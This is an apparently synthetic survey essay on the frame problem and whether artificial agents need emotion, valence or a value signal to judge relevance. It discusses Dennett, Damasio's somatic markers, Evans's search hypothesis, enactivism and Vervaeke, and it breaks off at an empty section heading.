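# Whether artificial agents need something like affect to judge what is relevant

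## What relevance, the frame problem and affect are

To judge relevance is to pick out, from everything an agent could consider, what bears on what it should do or believe now. People do this all day and hardly notice. In *Cognitive Wheels*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett describes someone making a midnight snack. That person knows an enormous number of facts, such as that mayonnaise does not dissolve knives and that a slice of bread is smaller than Mount Everest, and spends no time on any of them. But if the beer glass turns out to be glued to the shelf, the person is immediately surprised, because they were relying on a great deal of knowledge without going through it.

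How people manage this became a pressing question when artificial intelligence researchers tried to build machines that could do the same. One answer is that emotion makes whatever frightens or pleases a person stand out. If all relevance judgment works that way, and not only in people, an artificial agent will need something like affect. Affect is the family of states, such as emotions, moods, pleasure and pain, that are good or bad for the subject to be in. Other writers think the agent needs a living body, or only some internal measure of better and worse, or none of these. The disagreement is partly verbal, because "frame problem" has a narrow sense and a wide one, and people use "emotion" for several things that can occur separately.

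### Stating what an action leaves unchanged

The computer scientists McCarthy and Hayes introduced the term "frame problem" in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (1969). They wanted a program that would decide what to do by proving, in a formal language, that a strategy would reach its goal. Such a program needs sentences that describe how actions change the world. McCarthy and Hayes called anything whose value can differ from one situation to the next, such as a person's location, a "fluent".

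In one of McCarthy and Hayes's examples, a person who wants to talk to somebody else looks up the number in the telephone book and dials it. The premises are that the caller has the book and a telephone, the book lists the other person, and the other person is at home. Looking up a listed number gives the caller the number, and dialling it when the other person is at home starts a conversation. The proof that the two will talk fails, even though the premises seem sufficient, because dialling happens after the look-up and no premise rules out that looking up a number makes the telephone vanish or sends the other person out of the house. McCarthy and Hayes repaired the proof by adding premises that neither happens, and admitted that the additions were "quite ad hoc". They pointed out that with *n* actions and *m* fluents, one might have to write *mn* such conditions. A household robot with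 100 actions and 1,000 fluents would need up to 100,000 statements, nearly all of them saying that an action leaves a fluent unchanged.

What one would like to write instead is a single default: an action changes nothing except what there is reason to think it changes. The entry *The Frame Problem* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the common sense law of inertia and explains why classical logic cannot express it. In classical logic a new premise can add conclusions but never remove one. The default has an open-ended list of exceptions, so it needs conclusions that later information can cancel. Moving a chair does not change its colour, unless one moves it into a pot of paint. Logicians therefore built non-monotonic logics, in which conclusions can be withdrawn, and found that early versions gave absurd answers even to very simple stories. The computer scientist Raymond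 Reiter gave one solution a compact form, with a single axiom for each fluent *F*:

*F* holds after action *a* if and only if *a* makes *F* true, or *F* held before *a* and *a* does not make *F* false.

That replaces *mn* statements of no change with *m* axioms, provided the designer has listed every action that can make each fluent true or false. Several workable solutions now exist, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the technical problem "more-or-less solved". Engineers who do not represent the world in logical sentences, such as those who build robots that react directly to their surroundings, never had this problem.

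Language models have a similar problem. *ProRAC* (2025), a study of how they reason about sequences of actions, reports that they sometimes forget an object's state or update it wrongly, and links the error to the frame problem. Language models don't use frame axioms, so this is more a failure to track state than the frame problem as posed in 1969. The models studied are also now a year old.

Reiter's solution requires somebody to have listed everything that matters, which is the harder problem. McCarthy and Hayes anticipated it in the telephone example. The page with the number may be missing, the caller may be blind, the telephone system may be out of order, and one can keep adding difficulties indefinitely. They called "the impossibility of naming every conceivable thing that may go wrong" an important problem for artificial intelligence, but offered only tentative ideas about it.

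### The robot, the battery and the bomb

Dennett introduced the wide problem with a story about three robots. The first, R1, learns that its spare battery is in a locked room with a time bomb. It finds the key, sees that the battery is on a wagon, and plans to pull the wagon out. The plan works, but the bomb is on the wagon too. R1 had stored the bomb's position but did not infer that pulling out the wagon would bring the bomb along.

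Its designers build R1D1, which deduces the side-effects of a plan before acting. In the same room, R1D1 proves that pulling out the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. The bomb goes off just as it starts to prove that the wheels will turn more times than the wagon has wheels. The designers then add a method for marking each implication as relevant or irrelevant, and call the new robot R2D1. It is still outside the room when the bomb goes off again, because it is busy adding thousands of irrelevant implications to a list of things to ignore.

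R2D1 fails because sorting facts by relevance, one at a time, takes as long as using them. In a deductive system, labelling facts by relevance makes matters worse. Dennett cites the AI researcher Marvin Minsky's point that every added axiom lets the system prove more theorems and removes none. Axioms about relevance therefore leave all the useless theorems in place and add more about their uselessness. The robot has to leave most of what it knows unexamined and still examine roughly the right part. In the wide sense, the frame problem is how to find what is relevant without examining everything.

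More accurate knowledge would not solve the robot's problem. Dennett imagines that R1D1 knows the exact probability of every effect of its action: 0.7864 that the wheels will make an audible noise, 0.999996 that the room will contain no live elephants, 0.997 that the bomb will stay on the wagon. The robot still has to find the one belief that matters. Dennett uses the case to separate the frame problem from the problem of induction, the old problem of what justifies beliefs about the future. An agent could solve the problem of induction completely and still be unable to pick out the relevant belief. Fast look-up would not be enough either. A search engine can find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins in a fraction of a second, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, but someone first has to decide that the two are worth looking up together.

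A solution to the frame problem may be fast and fallible, since people overlook things too. Plenty of movers have carried a piano up the stairs only to find that it won't go round the corner, and it would be unfair to demand from a robot a guarantee that no human planner can give. But accepting a lower standard doesn't tell us how to meet it. An agent that stops thinking after ten seconds, whatever it has thought about, will be quick but will still bring out the bomb. *Cognition in Context* (Wheeler 2008) argues that cutting the search short helps only if what the agent considers roughly matches what is relevant.

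Not everyone thinks the wide problem should be called the frame problem. Lormand (1998), in *Frame Problem*, describes the philosophers' versions as only superficially related to the original annoyance in logic. This seems fair as a point about history, since one can solve the logical problem without making progress on R2D1's. The name is still used for both, and *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (2025) even recasts the frame problem as a written prompt for testing language models. The label doesn't affect the dispute about emotion. Those who think emotion solves the frame problem mean the wide one, and from here on this report uses "frame problem" in that sense unless otherwise stated.

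### Within a context and between contexts

What is relevant depends on what one is doing. If a robot takes a cup out of a cupboard to make tea, it matters that the cup is now within reach of the teapot. If the robot is cleaning the cupboard, the bare patch of shelf matters more. This suggests dividing the problem in two, as Wheeler did. The within-context problem (his term is "intra-context") is to find what is relevant once the situation is known. The between-context problem ("inter-context") is to work out which situation one is in when new kinds of situation keep turning up.

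The philosopher Madeleine Ransom, in *Why Emotions Do Not Solve the Frame Problem*, illustrates the difference with a woman who has no milk in her fridge. Whether that matters depends on whether she is at the supermarket, whether she has money with her and whether she is about to leave on holiday. If she is at the supermarket with money, doing the week's shopping, the missing milk is relevant. She then faces the within-context problem of deciding which of her many possible actions, and which of their many consequences, to consider. Rules of thumb help a lot with this. But if an earthquake strikes while she is in the shop, or she realises that she is late for dinner with a friend, the milk stops mattering. She can't use her rules for shopping to recognise that the context has changed. Ransom compares her to a student who has memorised many formulas but must still recognise when a situation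 calls for mathematics, and then which formula to use.

The same division applies to belief. Someone deciding what to think about a question has to determine which evidence bears on it (between contexts) and what existing knowledge to apply to that evidence (within a context). Ransom stresses this because most writing on emotion and relevance deals only with decisions about what to do.

Dreyfus (1992), in *What Computers Still Can't Do*, argues that trying to solve the between-context problem with rules for recognising contexts leads to a regress, because recognising each context requires a wider one. To pick out two dots in a picture as eyes, a program must already have recognised a face. To recognise the face, it must have separated shape and hair from shadows and highlights, which it can do only in some broader context, such as a domestic scene where one expects faces. That context has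 its own relevant features, and the program must read them as social rather than meteorological to attend to the people instead of the clouds. Wheeler makes a matching point about stored rules of thumb. Something has to select the right rule, and if that is a further rule, the same problem arises in selecting it.

Dreyfus considers stopping the regress by finding signs whose meaning never varies, such as the red spot that always means mating time to sticklebacks. He finds no such signs in human life, where the significance of any word or object can change with the situation. Ransom adds that even a finite regress is a problem, because a long enough chain of contexts takes too long to work through.

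The argument is strong against a machine that starts from meaningless elements and assembles a situation from them by rule. It is weaker against other designs, and Dreyfus himself gives the reason. On his account, people are always already in some situation, carried over from a moment ago, and they update it as things happen. An agent that works this way doesn't need to find a starting point. It still needs some way to determine when to drop the shopping and run, and emotion is one candidate. Much early AI research could put this question off because, as Wheeler remarks, its programs worked in small closed worlds where a designer could write down in advance every context that might arise and everything that might matter in it.

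### Affect, feeling and value

In *Do bots feel bad?*, the philosopher Iwan Williams (2026) defines affective states as those that feel good or bad to be in, and valence as the dimension of pleasantness and unpleasantness along which they vary. Affective states include nausea, boredom, the pleasure of a joke and the frustration of failing to recall a name. An emotion, such as fear or delight, is an affective episode that is usually about something, while a mood lasts longer and may be about nothing in particular. "Feeling" means what it is like to be in an affective state. Some philosophers hold that valence requires experience, and others allow unconscious valence. To avoid that dispute, Williams says a state has "functional valence" if it plays the causal role of valence, whether or not anything is felt.

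A value signal is any internal quantity that ranks states or options as better or worse for the agent's goals, and it need not be affect.

Suppose a cook burns a hand on a hot pan handle, which shows how these differ. The pain is an affective state, its unpleasantness is its valence, and the hurt as the cook experiences it is the feeling. The cook's sudden fear when next reaching for that pan is an emotion. Someone nearby can believe that the cook is in pain without being in pain themselves. The cook's settled opinion that burns are bad, which the cook holds even when calm and unhurt, is a value judgement, not an affective state.

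Suppose a robot arm works at the stove, and its planning program takes fifty points off any plan in which the gripper touches metal above sixty degrees. The arm therefore avoids hot handles. The score is a value signal, and there is no reason to call it anything more. Suppose engineers then give the robot an internal state that rises spontaneously when the gripper heats up, rises further with greater heat, and fades slowly afterwards. This state moves the robot both to let go of the pan and to do whatever will reduce the state itself, much as a person with a headache takes a painkiller. Williams draws these features from the literature on valence, which has a sign and a strength, arises spontaneously in response to events, and motivates action both on the world and on the experience. A robot with such a state would have at least a fair claim to functional valence, even if it felt nothing.

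Motivation alone would not be enough to support that claim. A person with an addiction can want something badly, get it, and take little pleasure in it. Williams cites evidence that wanting and liking depend on different brain networks in mammals. A state that only drives pursuit might therefore be closer to desire than to pleasure.

It is unsettled how much of the human pattern a machine must share before the word "valence" applies, and Williams leaves this open. If a signed quantity that varies in strength and responds to events is enough, then a great many value signals qualify, and the question of whether agents need functional valence or only a value signal has almost no content. The question is substantive only if valence is defined more richly, to include the pull towards changing the state itself and the other effects that pain and pleasure have on thought and behaviour.

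### Four claims about what relevance requires

With these terms one can state what is in dispute. Here are four claims about what an agent must have in order to judge relevance well in an open world, from the most demanding to the least:

1. **Felt emotion.** The agent must have emotions, and must feel them.
2. **Functional valence.** The agent must have states that do the causal work of pleasantness and unpleasantness, felt or not.
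3. **A value signal.** The agent must have some internal quantity that ranks states or options as better or worse, and this may be as plain as the robot arm's score.
4. **No evaluative signal.** The agent can do without any such quantity.

Anyone who accepts the claim about felt emotion must also accept the claims about functional valence and value signals, since a felt emotion involves both. The last claim contradicts all the others. A single agent that judged relevance well and felt nothing would refute the claim about felt emotion, but there is no agreed way to establish that an agent feels nothing. The claims about functional valence and value signals are easier to test, because they concern causes that an experimenter can look for inside a system and interfere with.

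The meaning of each claim depends on which agents it covers. The claim that people need emotion to judge relevance is about human brains, and evidence from human patients can support it. The claim that every agent needs emotion is much bolder, and such evidence alone cannot establish it. Dennett's title, "Cognitive Wheels," alludes to the reason. Hardly any animal has wheels, yet carts move well on them. A person may need legs to walk, but legs are only one good way of moving, and emotion may likewise be only one good way of judging relevance. Dennett's own worry was the converse, that a robot might manage well by methods that reveal nothing about how people do it. Both points rest on the same possible difference between human and machine methods.

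Ransom sorts philosophers' and scientists' claims about emotion by whether emotion is supposed to solve the problem or only help with it, and by whether the problem is the within-context or the between-context one. Many authors do not specify which they mean, and some of the bolder claims look much more modest once this is specified. Ransom concludes that emotion helps within a context but not between contexts.

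The four positions in the debate line up with the four claims only roughly:

- The view that emotion picks out what is relevant defends the claim about felt emotion for human beings, as in the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio's theory of somatic markers (learned bodily responses that tag an option as good or bad before the person has fully considered it), and those who extend it to machines usually ask for no more than functional valence.
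- The view that relevance requires a body with needs, which Dreyfus reaches by tracing relevance to purposes and purposes to bodily needs, comes closest to the claim about functional valence, for any agent, with the added condition that a living body must supply it.
- The view that a value signal is enough defends the third claim, usually with the value function of reinforcement learning (the expected future reward from a given state) as its model, and treats affect as the human version of something replaceable.
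- The view that relevance can be learned from prediction alone defends the fourth claim, that an agent which has learned well enough what tends to go with what needs no further signal to tell it what matters.

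## The view that emotion picks out what is relevant

The philosopher Ronald de Sousa first suggested this view in a 1979 article and explicitly connected it with the frame problem in *The Rationality of Emotion* (1987). He starts from a puzzle about memory. People should leave irrelevant facts in memory, but it seems they can find out that a fact is irrelevant only by retrieving it. De Sousa proposes that emotions solve this problem by "controlling the salience of features of perception and reasoning", or how much those features stand out. A person feeling an emotion takes in less information, draws fewer of the endless inferences available, and chooses among fewer options. Majeed's *What Can Information Encapsulation Tell Us About Emotional Rationality?* examines this proposal in detail.

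Majeed's example is a woman who loves beauty and is walking alone down a dark alley. Normally she would stop to admire the yellow streetlight reflected on the wet pavement. A noise she doesn't recognise frightens her, so she attends to it and starts thinking about how to respond to a threat. She does this without comparing the noise with the reflection and concluding that the noise matters more.

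Reasoning alone could not pick out what is relevant, because a person who checked everything for relevance would run out of time, as Dennett's robots did. Majeed finds a further reason in de Sousa's discussion. There may be infinitely many inferences to draw, in which case no amount of time would be enough. De Sousa sums this up as "no logic determines salience", meaning that the rules of valid inference don't determine what to notice or what to ask.

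These are reasons why reasoning can't pick out what is relevant, but a defender of the view still has to explain how emotion can. Majeed's explanation relies on valence. Because fear feels bad, the thing a person fears appears bad to them, and people attend to whatever appears good or bad and neglect the rest.

To be useful, emotions must also attach to the right things. De Sousa thinks people learn this from what he calls paradigm scenarios, in which a small child learns what kind of situation goes with fear or anger and how people normally respond to it. Stories, art and literature later refine these patterns. Seager, in *Frame Problems, Emotions and Axiological Projectivism*, gives the example of a pilot who is terrified by a red light on the instrument panel. Nobody has an innate fear of red lights, so the pilot must have acquired this one. But the fear is fast because the pilot has already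 learned, slowly, what the light means. Paradigm scenarios therefore explain relevance judgment less well in situations unlike earlier ones, which keep arising in an open world.

Seager argues that de Sousa's proposal explains people's mistakes as well as their successes. One of his cases is a worker who was filling a petrol tanker with water to drive out the flammable vapour. It was too dark to see the water level, so he lit a cigarette lighter. The inference he missed was very easy, and Seager observes that failures to see what is relevant seldom involve long chains of reasoning. A lack of timely fear would explain the worker's mistake, but tiredness or distraction would explain it equally well, so the case is weak evidence for de Sousa.

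### Seeing the world as good and bad

De Sousa holds that emotions let people perceive value in things, much as vision lets them perceive shape, and that these values are real features of the world. Seager thinks the mind projects them. He compares them with colour. A tomato looks evenly coated in red, but physicists have trouble finding any property of the tomato as simple as the red we see. Similarly, a cliff edge looks dangerous, although danger doesn't correspond to any simple physical property.

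Seager argues that projected values are still a good guide to what matters, because they correspond to what the psychologist J. J. Gibson called affordances. These are what an animal's surroundings offer it for good or ill, such as ground firm enough to walk on. Animals that saw value in the wrong things tended to die, which kept the projections roughly in line with the animals' needs. Human culture then extended the same mechanism to warning lights, fairness and scientific discoveries.

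If this is right, the facts that matter already look different from the others when people perceive them. People don't sort the facts by relevance afterward, the way Dennett's robot R2D1 tried to. That would explain why judging relevance feels effortless, but not how the brain does it. Before a scene can look dangerous, something must work out which of its countless features make it dangerous. Seager says he doesn't need to know this mechanism for his purposes. That's reasonable in a theory of what emotion is, but someone trying to build a machine that judges relevance would need to know it.

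Seager also uses the failures of AI systems to show how hard it is to judge relevance. For example, the language model GPT-3 gave 50,000 as the solution to *x* + 40,000 = 100,000. Such examples are now weak evidence, because current models solve far harder problems.

### Damasio's somatic markers

Dennett thought de Sousa's proposal was promising but, as Ransom reports, regretted that nobody had a concrete plan for implementing it. The best-known candidate for a mechanism comes from Antonio Damasio, who developed it to explain the behavior of patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the frontal lobes. These patients kept their intelligence but showed little emotion and made ruinous decisions about their own lives.

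*The somatic marker hypothesis and the possible functions of the prefrontal cortex* (Damasio, 1996) describes how the mechanism works in healthy people. Suppose a woman once lent money to a cousin, never got it back, and was miserable about it for months. A friend now asks her for a loan.

1. When the first loan went wrong, her stomach tightened and her heart raced. Her ventromedial prefrontal cortex recorded a link between that kind of outcome and that kind of bodily state. The link contains neither the facts nor the feeling, only a way of setting off the feeling again.
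2. When the friend asks, she remembers her cousin and imagines losing the money. At almost the same time, the link activates parts of the brain that produce emotion, such as the amygdala.
3. The old bodily state returns in one of two ways. Her stomach may really tighten, and her brain registers the change. Damasio calls this the "body loop". Or the brain areas that sense the body may take on the same pattern directly, without any change in the body. He calls this the "as if body loop" and suspects that people use it more often.
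4. Because the bodily state occurs together with the image of losing the money, it marks that outcome as bad. If she is aware of the state, it works as an alarm. If she isn't, it can still bias her thinking, for instance through the brain chemical dopamine.
5. She drops the idea of lending the full sum without working through the details. She then reasons about what is left, such as lending less or refusing.

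A pleasant bodily state would have worked as an incentive instead. Damasio adds that emotional bodily states strengthen attention and working memory, which helps a person process the relevant facts. Without these bodily markers, he writes, options become "virtually equalized". The person then has to reason through many possible outcomes, which is slow and may leave out the lessons of experience.

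Damasio's claim is modest in one respect. The markers reduce the options to a number small enough for ordinary reasoning, but the person still has to weigh the advantages and disadvantages of those that remain. Damasio doesn't present this as a solution to the frame problem.

The theory also gives only limited support to the claim that an agent must *feel* emotion. Damasio thinks that many important choices involve feelings, but he allows that markers can work without the person noticing them. An unnoticed marker is at most a case of functional valence. Because of the "as if" loop, a decision also need not involve any change in the body at the time, although the brain's pattern still represents a bodily state.

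### Where in a decision a marker could act

Linquist and Bartol argue in *Two Myths about Somatic Markers* that there are many somatic marker hypotheses, although people often speak of just one. They divide a decision into five stages, which may overlap, and find suggestions in the work of Damasio and his colleagues that markers act at each stage.

| Stage | What a marker might do | Example |
|---|---|---|
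| Recognising that one has to decide | Alert the person | A girl whose mother scolded her for chasing a ball into the road feels alarm the next time a ball rolls there |
| Generating options | Sustain attention and working memory | A guest who knows nobody at a party thinks of joining a conversation or standing by the punch bowl |
| Deliberating | Pick out the factors that matter, or end the search for more | An airline passenger choosing between lasagne and beef ignores whether the row number is odd |
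| Evaluating | Give each option a value, or rank the options | The thought of dry beef counts against the beef |
| Acting | Provide motivation | The passenger actually asks for the lasagne |

Deliberation is the stage most directly concerned with relevance, and Linquist and Bartol distinguish two hypotheses about it. The Relevance Hypothesis is that markers help a person identify the factors that bear on a decision, and the Search Hypothesis is that they limit how long the person keeps looking. Either ability could fail without the other. For example, someone who takes the row number into account when choosing a meal has failed to see what is relevant, while someone who spends hours comparing the menus, seating and atmosphere of restaurants is considering only relevant things but can't stop searching.

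Recognising that one has to decide also involves relevance, but between contexts, since the girl has to notice that a game has become a matter of road safety. Generating options involves relevance within a context, because the guest must think of a few sensible actions among very many possible ones. On Damasio's account, though, markers only sustain this process and do not determine which options come up. Evaluation mostly comes after a person has found the relevant facts, but it can still help, because an option rejected early needs no further thought. Acting on a decision has nothing to do with relevance.

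The number of hypotheses grows because markers might be necessary at a stage or merely contribute to it, and might improve its speed, its accuracy or both. Markers have six possible roles before the final stage, if the two parts of deliberation and the two parts of evaluation are counted separately. Each role can be necessary or contributing and can bring any of the three kinds of improvement, which gives 36 hypotheses, and two more about motivation make 38. Bartol and Linquist (2015), in *How do Somatic Markers Feature in Decision Making?*, provide evidence that scientists have interpreted the hypothesis in different ways. Evidence for one version may not support another. For example, a finding that markers speed up evaluation wouldn't show that people need them to find relevant facts.

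Linquist and Bartol think that markers most likely act at the beginning or the end of a decision, partly because Damasio's patient Elliot did well on laboratory tests of the stages in between. If markers mainly provide motivation, we learn little about relevance from them. But if they mainly alert people that a decision is due, they help with the between-context problem, where Ransom thinks emotion can't help.

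### Emotion as a way of pruning a search

The philosopher Dylan Evans offers a more precise account of how emotion could limit deliberation, which he calls the search hypothesis. As Ransom explains it, Evans borrows a model of problem solving from the AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, in which thinking about a decision is like growing a tree. The first branches are the possible actions, and each action branches into its consequences, which branch into further consequences. The thinker needs a search strategy to choose which branch to explore first, and a test to tell whether a branch is good enough to accept or bad enough to drop. Evans holds that emotions provide both.

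Suppose that someone has three options, each with three consequences, and that each of those has three further consequences. A complete search examines 3 + 9 + 27 = 39 items. Now suppose that one item in every group of three feels bad enough to drop, along with everything that would follow from it. The person considers three options and keeps two, considers their six consequences and keeps four, and then considers twelve further consequences, which makes 3 + 6 + 12 = 21 items. If the person drops two out of every three, the search examines only 3 + 3 + 3 = 9 items.

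In general, if each group has *b* items and the person keeps *k* of them, a search *d* levels deep examines *b*(1 + *k* + *k*² + … + *k*<sup>*d*−1</sup>) items. The saving becomes much larger as the tree gets deeper:

| Items kept out of every three | Items examined, three levels | Items examined, ten levels |
|---|---|---|
| Three (no pruning) | 39 | 88,572 |
| Two | 21 | 3,069 |
| One | 9 | 30 |

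Even so, a person who keeps two out of three has twice as much to consider at each new level, and must stop somewhere. On Evans's account, the search ends when an option feels good enough. To explain how this might work, Ransom suggests that an important decision could require a stronger positive feeling before the person accepts an option, and that the strength of the person's feelings could indicate how important the decision is.

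Evans doesn't say how emotions would determine which branch to explore first. Ransom suggests the rule "expand the most emotionally salient option first", but points out that it works only if the feeling is attached to the option itself. The woman in the loan example may feel uneasy at the mere word "loan". But someone who has to imagine what a loan might lead to before feeling anything has already started exploring the tree without a feeling to guide the search.

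Eliminating options by feeling can also remove the best one. A person who dropped every plan with an unpleasant first step would never go to the dentist. Ransom makes the related point about value that people seek out horror films and public speaking, which frighten them, and try to avoid cigarettes and junk food, which they enjoy. A defender of emotion can answer that drawing attention to something is different from deciding what to do about it. Fear of the dentist may keep the appointment in mind without making the person cancel it. This answer works well for de Sousa, who needs emotion only to direct attention. It helps Evans less, because his account needs bad feelings to eliminate options.

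The example also began with three options, each with three consequences. A real person could do countless things, most of them pointless, and Ransom notes that nobody could generate them all and then go through them. Something must bring a few sensible options to mind before feelings can narrow them down. Evans's hypothesis is mainly about consequences and does not explain how those options come to mind.

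### From people to machines

The computer scientist Rosalind Picard applied the idea to AI in *Affective Computing* (1997). In a passage Ransom quotes about how quickly possibilities multiply, she argues that AI researchers had ignored "the use of feelings and intuition to guide reasoning". She adds that emotion is integral to human decision making and that engineers might be able to give it to computers.

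The evolutionary psychologists Timothy Ketelaar and Peter Todd argued in 2001 that emotions help the human mind avoid the frame problem by determining which information it attends to "in the first place". This claim is stronger than Evans's because it covers what a person considers at all, not only what they drop afterwards. Their claim is about people, but the reason they give is that the human mind has limited computing power, and every real machine has that limitation too.

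Megill and Cogburn (2005), in *Easy's gettin' harder all the time*, respond to a major objection to the computational theory of mind, the view that thinking is a kind of computation. The objection is that if the theory were true, the frame problem ought to make people get stuck as Dennett's robots do. Megill and Cogburn reply that some people do get stuck. They interpret patients with damage to the emotional centres of the brain as suffering from the frame problem, and say that somatic markers protect everyone else. They conclude that the evidence about emotion, paradoxically, supports the computational theory. If they are right, emotion is part of human computation rather than an alternative to it, and there is no obvious reason why engineers couldn't build something like it.

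None of these arguments shows that a machine must use emotion, since emotion may be only one good way of picking out what is relevant. In the search tree, a program that dropped the same items as the person because of a learned numerical score would also examine 21 items instead of 39. A defender who thinks machines need more than a score must therefore point to something else that emotion does. Damasio suggests one possibility, that emotion strengthens attention and memory as well as marking options. But an engineer could also let a score control how much attention a program gives to each item, so the defender would have to explain why that isn't enough.

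### How much emotion can do within a context

Ransom accepts that emotion helps people find what is relevant once they know what situation they are in, but argues that it is not enough on its own. One reason is that people's resources, background knowledge and habits also limit the options they consider. For example, most commuters might well enjoy taking a private helicopter to work, but they never consider it because they don't have one.

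A defender can reply that emotion may have shaped the commuter's habits. On Damasio's account, a route that once made someone disastrously late could acquire a bad marker, and eventually the person might stop thinking of it. Looking only at what the commuter feels this morning would then underestimate the role of emotion. But the reply doesn't explain every option that commuters fail to consider. They could also walk to work backwards, and it seems more likely that this never occurs to them than that they once felt bad about it. So emotion may do more than it appears to, but Ransom's objection to the claim that emotion alone picks out what is relevant still stands.

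Ransom also points out that many practical decisions evoke little emotion. People may care about the outcome but have no feelings about the particular consequences they need to compare, and they might rely on what they know instead. In such cases there are too few markers for emotion to select or eliminate much.

Damasio can reply that a marker may influence a decision without attracting attention. He accepts that many everyday decisions involve no feeling, but denies that this shows that no bodily state, real or simulated, was at work. This is a reasonable answer to anyone who relies on introspection, but it makes the theory harder to test. If a defender may assume a hidden marker whenever someone decides well, no ordinary decision could count against the theory. The defender therefore needs independent evidence of the bodily state or of its pattern in the brain. Otherwise, "marker" would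 just mean "whatever biases the choice", and the theory would be indistinguishable from the view that a value signal is enough.

Ransom's remaining doubt is whether markers are necessary for theoretical reasoning, that is, for working out what to believe. Patients with ventromedial damage, who according to Damasio can't reactivate their markers, show no deficit in this kind of reasoning.

The best reply appeals to emotions directed at knowledge, such as curiosity, doubt and surprise. Ransom mentions a 2011 proposal by Matthew Hurley, Daniel Dennett and Reginald Adams that such emotions serve as mental shortcuts. Seager likewise describes the joy someone may feel at the confirmation of the Higgs boson, a particle physicists had long sought. A detective's nagging doubt about an alibi does seem to direct attention before the detective can explain the doubt.

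The patients' good performance is still a difficulty for this reply, but a defender could respond in two ways. Ransom records a suggestion that the patients may have a limited deficit after all, perhaps in reasoning by analogy. Alternatively, their curiosity and surprise may not depend on the damaged region. Damasio says that basic stimuli, such as a startling noise, produce bodily reactions through a simpler brain network than the one that handles learned associations, so ventromedial damage need not remove every kind of emotion. That leaves open whether curiosity also survives. If it does, the patients are no evidence against emotion in theoretical reasoning, but the defender must then rely on something other than the learned markers of Damasio's theory, and still has to explain how curiosity leads people to the right piece of evidence.

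## The view that relevance requires a body with needs

De Sousa and Damasio explain how fear or a remembered loss makes a fact stand out, but they start with someone who already has something to lose. Other writers think relevance requires having something to lose, because things matter only to a being that can fare well or badly. A computer can't, so on this view nothing is relevant to it, however much it knows. The philosopher John Haugeland complained in 1979 that the trouble with artificial intelligence was that computers "don't give a damn".

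Dreyfus, who traced people's purposes back to bodily needs, reached a similar position. He also thought that having a body narrows what is relevant, as Reynolds (2024) describes in detail in *Framing the predictive mind*. Because its body has a position and a limited reach, an animal perceives a predator as near or far without working it out, and may feel safe from a close one if there is a river in between. Skills narrow what is relevant further. Someone mending a fence sees the hammer and nails as things to use, but still stops on hearing that the washing machine has finished. Dreyfus thought that such trained habits let people switch contexts without a rule for recognising each context.

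Needs and skills can occur separately. A paralysed person has needs but few bodily skills, while a factory robot has reach and position but no needs. Needs might explain why anything matters to an agent, and skills might explain how it notices what matters now, so evidence about skills is not evidence about needs. Dreyfus and his brother Stuart reported that chess masters keep playing well while counting, which suggests that they see good moves instead of reasoning them out. But chess programs with no body and no needs now beat every master. A defender could fairly answer that chess is a closed game, in which nobody has to work out what is relevant, but that also makes the masters' skill weak evidence about open worlds.

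### Sense-making in living things

Enactivists hold that cognition consists in an organism's active dealings with its surroundings. Evan Thompson, in *Mind in Life* (2007), traces relevance to life itself. The standard example is a bacterium swimming toward sugar. Sugar is physically one molecule among many, and it is food only because the bacterium has to keep rebuilding itself and can use sugar to do so. Enactivists call it "sense-making" when an organism treats its surroundings as good or bad for itself.

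*Transforming Agency. On the mode of existence of Large Language Models* (2024) applies three conditions for agency from this tradition, all of which the bacterium meets. An agent must mark itself off from its surroundings (individuality), have norms by which it can succeed or fail (normativity), and control some of its exchanges with the world instead of merely undergoing them (interactional asymmetry).

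Whether the bacterium has affect depends on how widely one uses the word. Giovanna Colombetti uses it very widely in *The Feeling Body* (2014), arguing that sense-making is already affective because no organism is indifferent to its own condition. She calls this basic kind of affect "primordial affectivity", and it doesn't require a nervous system. If she is right, every organism that judges relevance has affect, but this tells us little about emotions like the fear a person feels in a dark alley.

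*Transforming Agency* also allows for norms that don't come from metabolism. People pursue goals that go beyond biological values, and their habits can form a network that maintains its own identity. This is a large concession, because if a network of habits can make things matter, a living body may be only the most familiar source of stakes.

### Relevance realization

The cognitive scientist John Vervaeke is more interested in how a system selects what is relevant. In *Relevance Realization and the Emerging Framework in Cognitive Science* (2012), Vervaeke, Lillicrap and Richards argue that problems throughout cognitive science depend on explaining relevance realization, the self-organising process by which a cognitive system comes to treat some things as relevant. Vervaeke thinks there can be a theory of this process but not of relevance itself.

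Relevant things don't share properties that let scientists predict what the next one will be like, as samples of gold do. An action has countless side effects, and Vervaeke and Ferraro (2013), in *Relevance, Meaning and the Cognitive Science of Wisdom*, point out that those worth considering don't form a stable class. When R1 pulls out its wagon, the side effect that matters is that the bomb moves, whereas when someone makes a joke at a funeral, it's that the widow hears. In *Episode 30* of his lecture series, Vervaeke compares relevance with biological fitness. No trait makes an animal fit everywhere, since thick fur helps in the Arctic but can kill in a desert. Darwin explained how a process keeps adapting organisms to changing surroundings, rather than looking for such a trait.

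This argument rules out a list of relevant features, but not every general definition. *Fodor's Frame Problem and Relevance Theory* (Sperber and Wilson, 1996) defends a theory on which information is more relevant the more it improves a person's beliefs and the less effort it takes to process. On that definition, the same fact can be relevant today and irrelevant tomorrow. Biologists can likewise define fitness by expected offspring, although no trait guarantees fitness. But Vervaeke wants to explain how an agent finds the relevant information before processing it, and a definition doesn't explain that.

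He thinks that relevance comes from opposing pressures, the most general of which are efficiency and resilience. Suppose a woman is picking mushrooms in a wood. She can exploit the hollow where she has already found some, or explore elsewhere. She can focus on mushrooms, or diversify her attention to include the weather and the fading light. She can rely on one general rule, such as looking under beech trees, or learn the peculiarities of each spot. She would strip the hollow and then be caught in the dark if she always did the efficient thing, but she would go home with an empty basket if she always kept her options open. So the balance has to shift as results come in, and this changes what she notices. When the hollow stops yielding mushrooms, the pressure to explore grows, and a path she had ignored becomes relevant.

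Vervaeke and his colleagues' 2012 theory doesn't require affect. None of the opposed pressures is an emotion, and nothing in the balancing has to feel good or bad. It comes closest to requiring affect where priorities shift with internal states such as hunger and fullness, but an engineer could represent those with numbers. The theory does require something that counts as doing better or worse, because otherwise the woman's results couldn't shift the balance. It therefore supports the claim about a value signal more than the claim about functional valence.

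Reynolds objects that trade-offs of this kind are too general to select anything in particular. The pressure to explore doesn't favour any of the countless directions the woman could take, so something else must make the path stand out rather than the brambles.

### The argument that no algorithm can realize relevance

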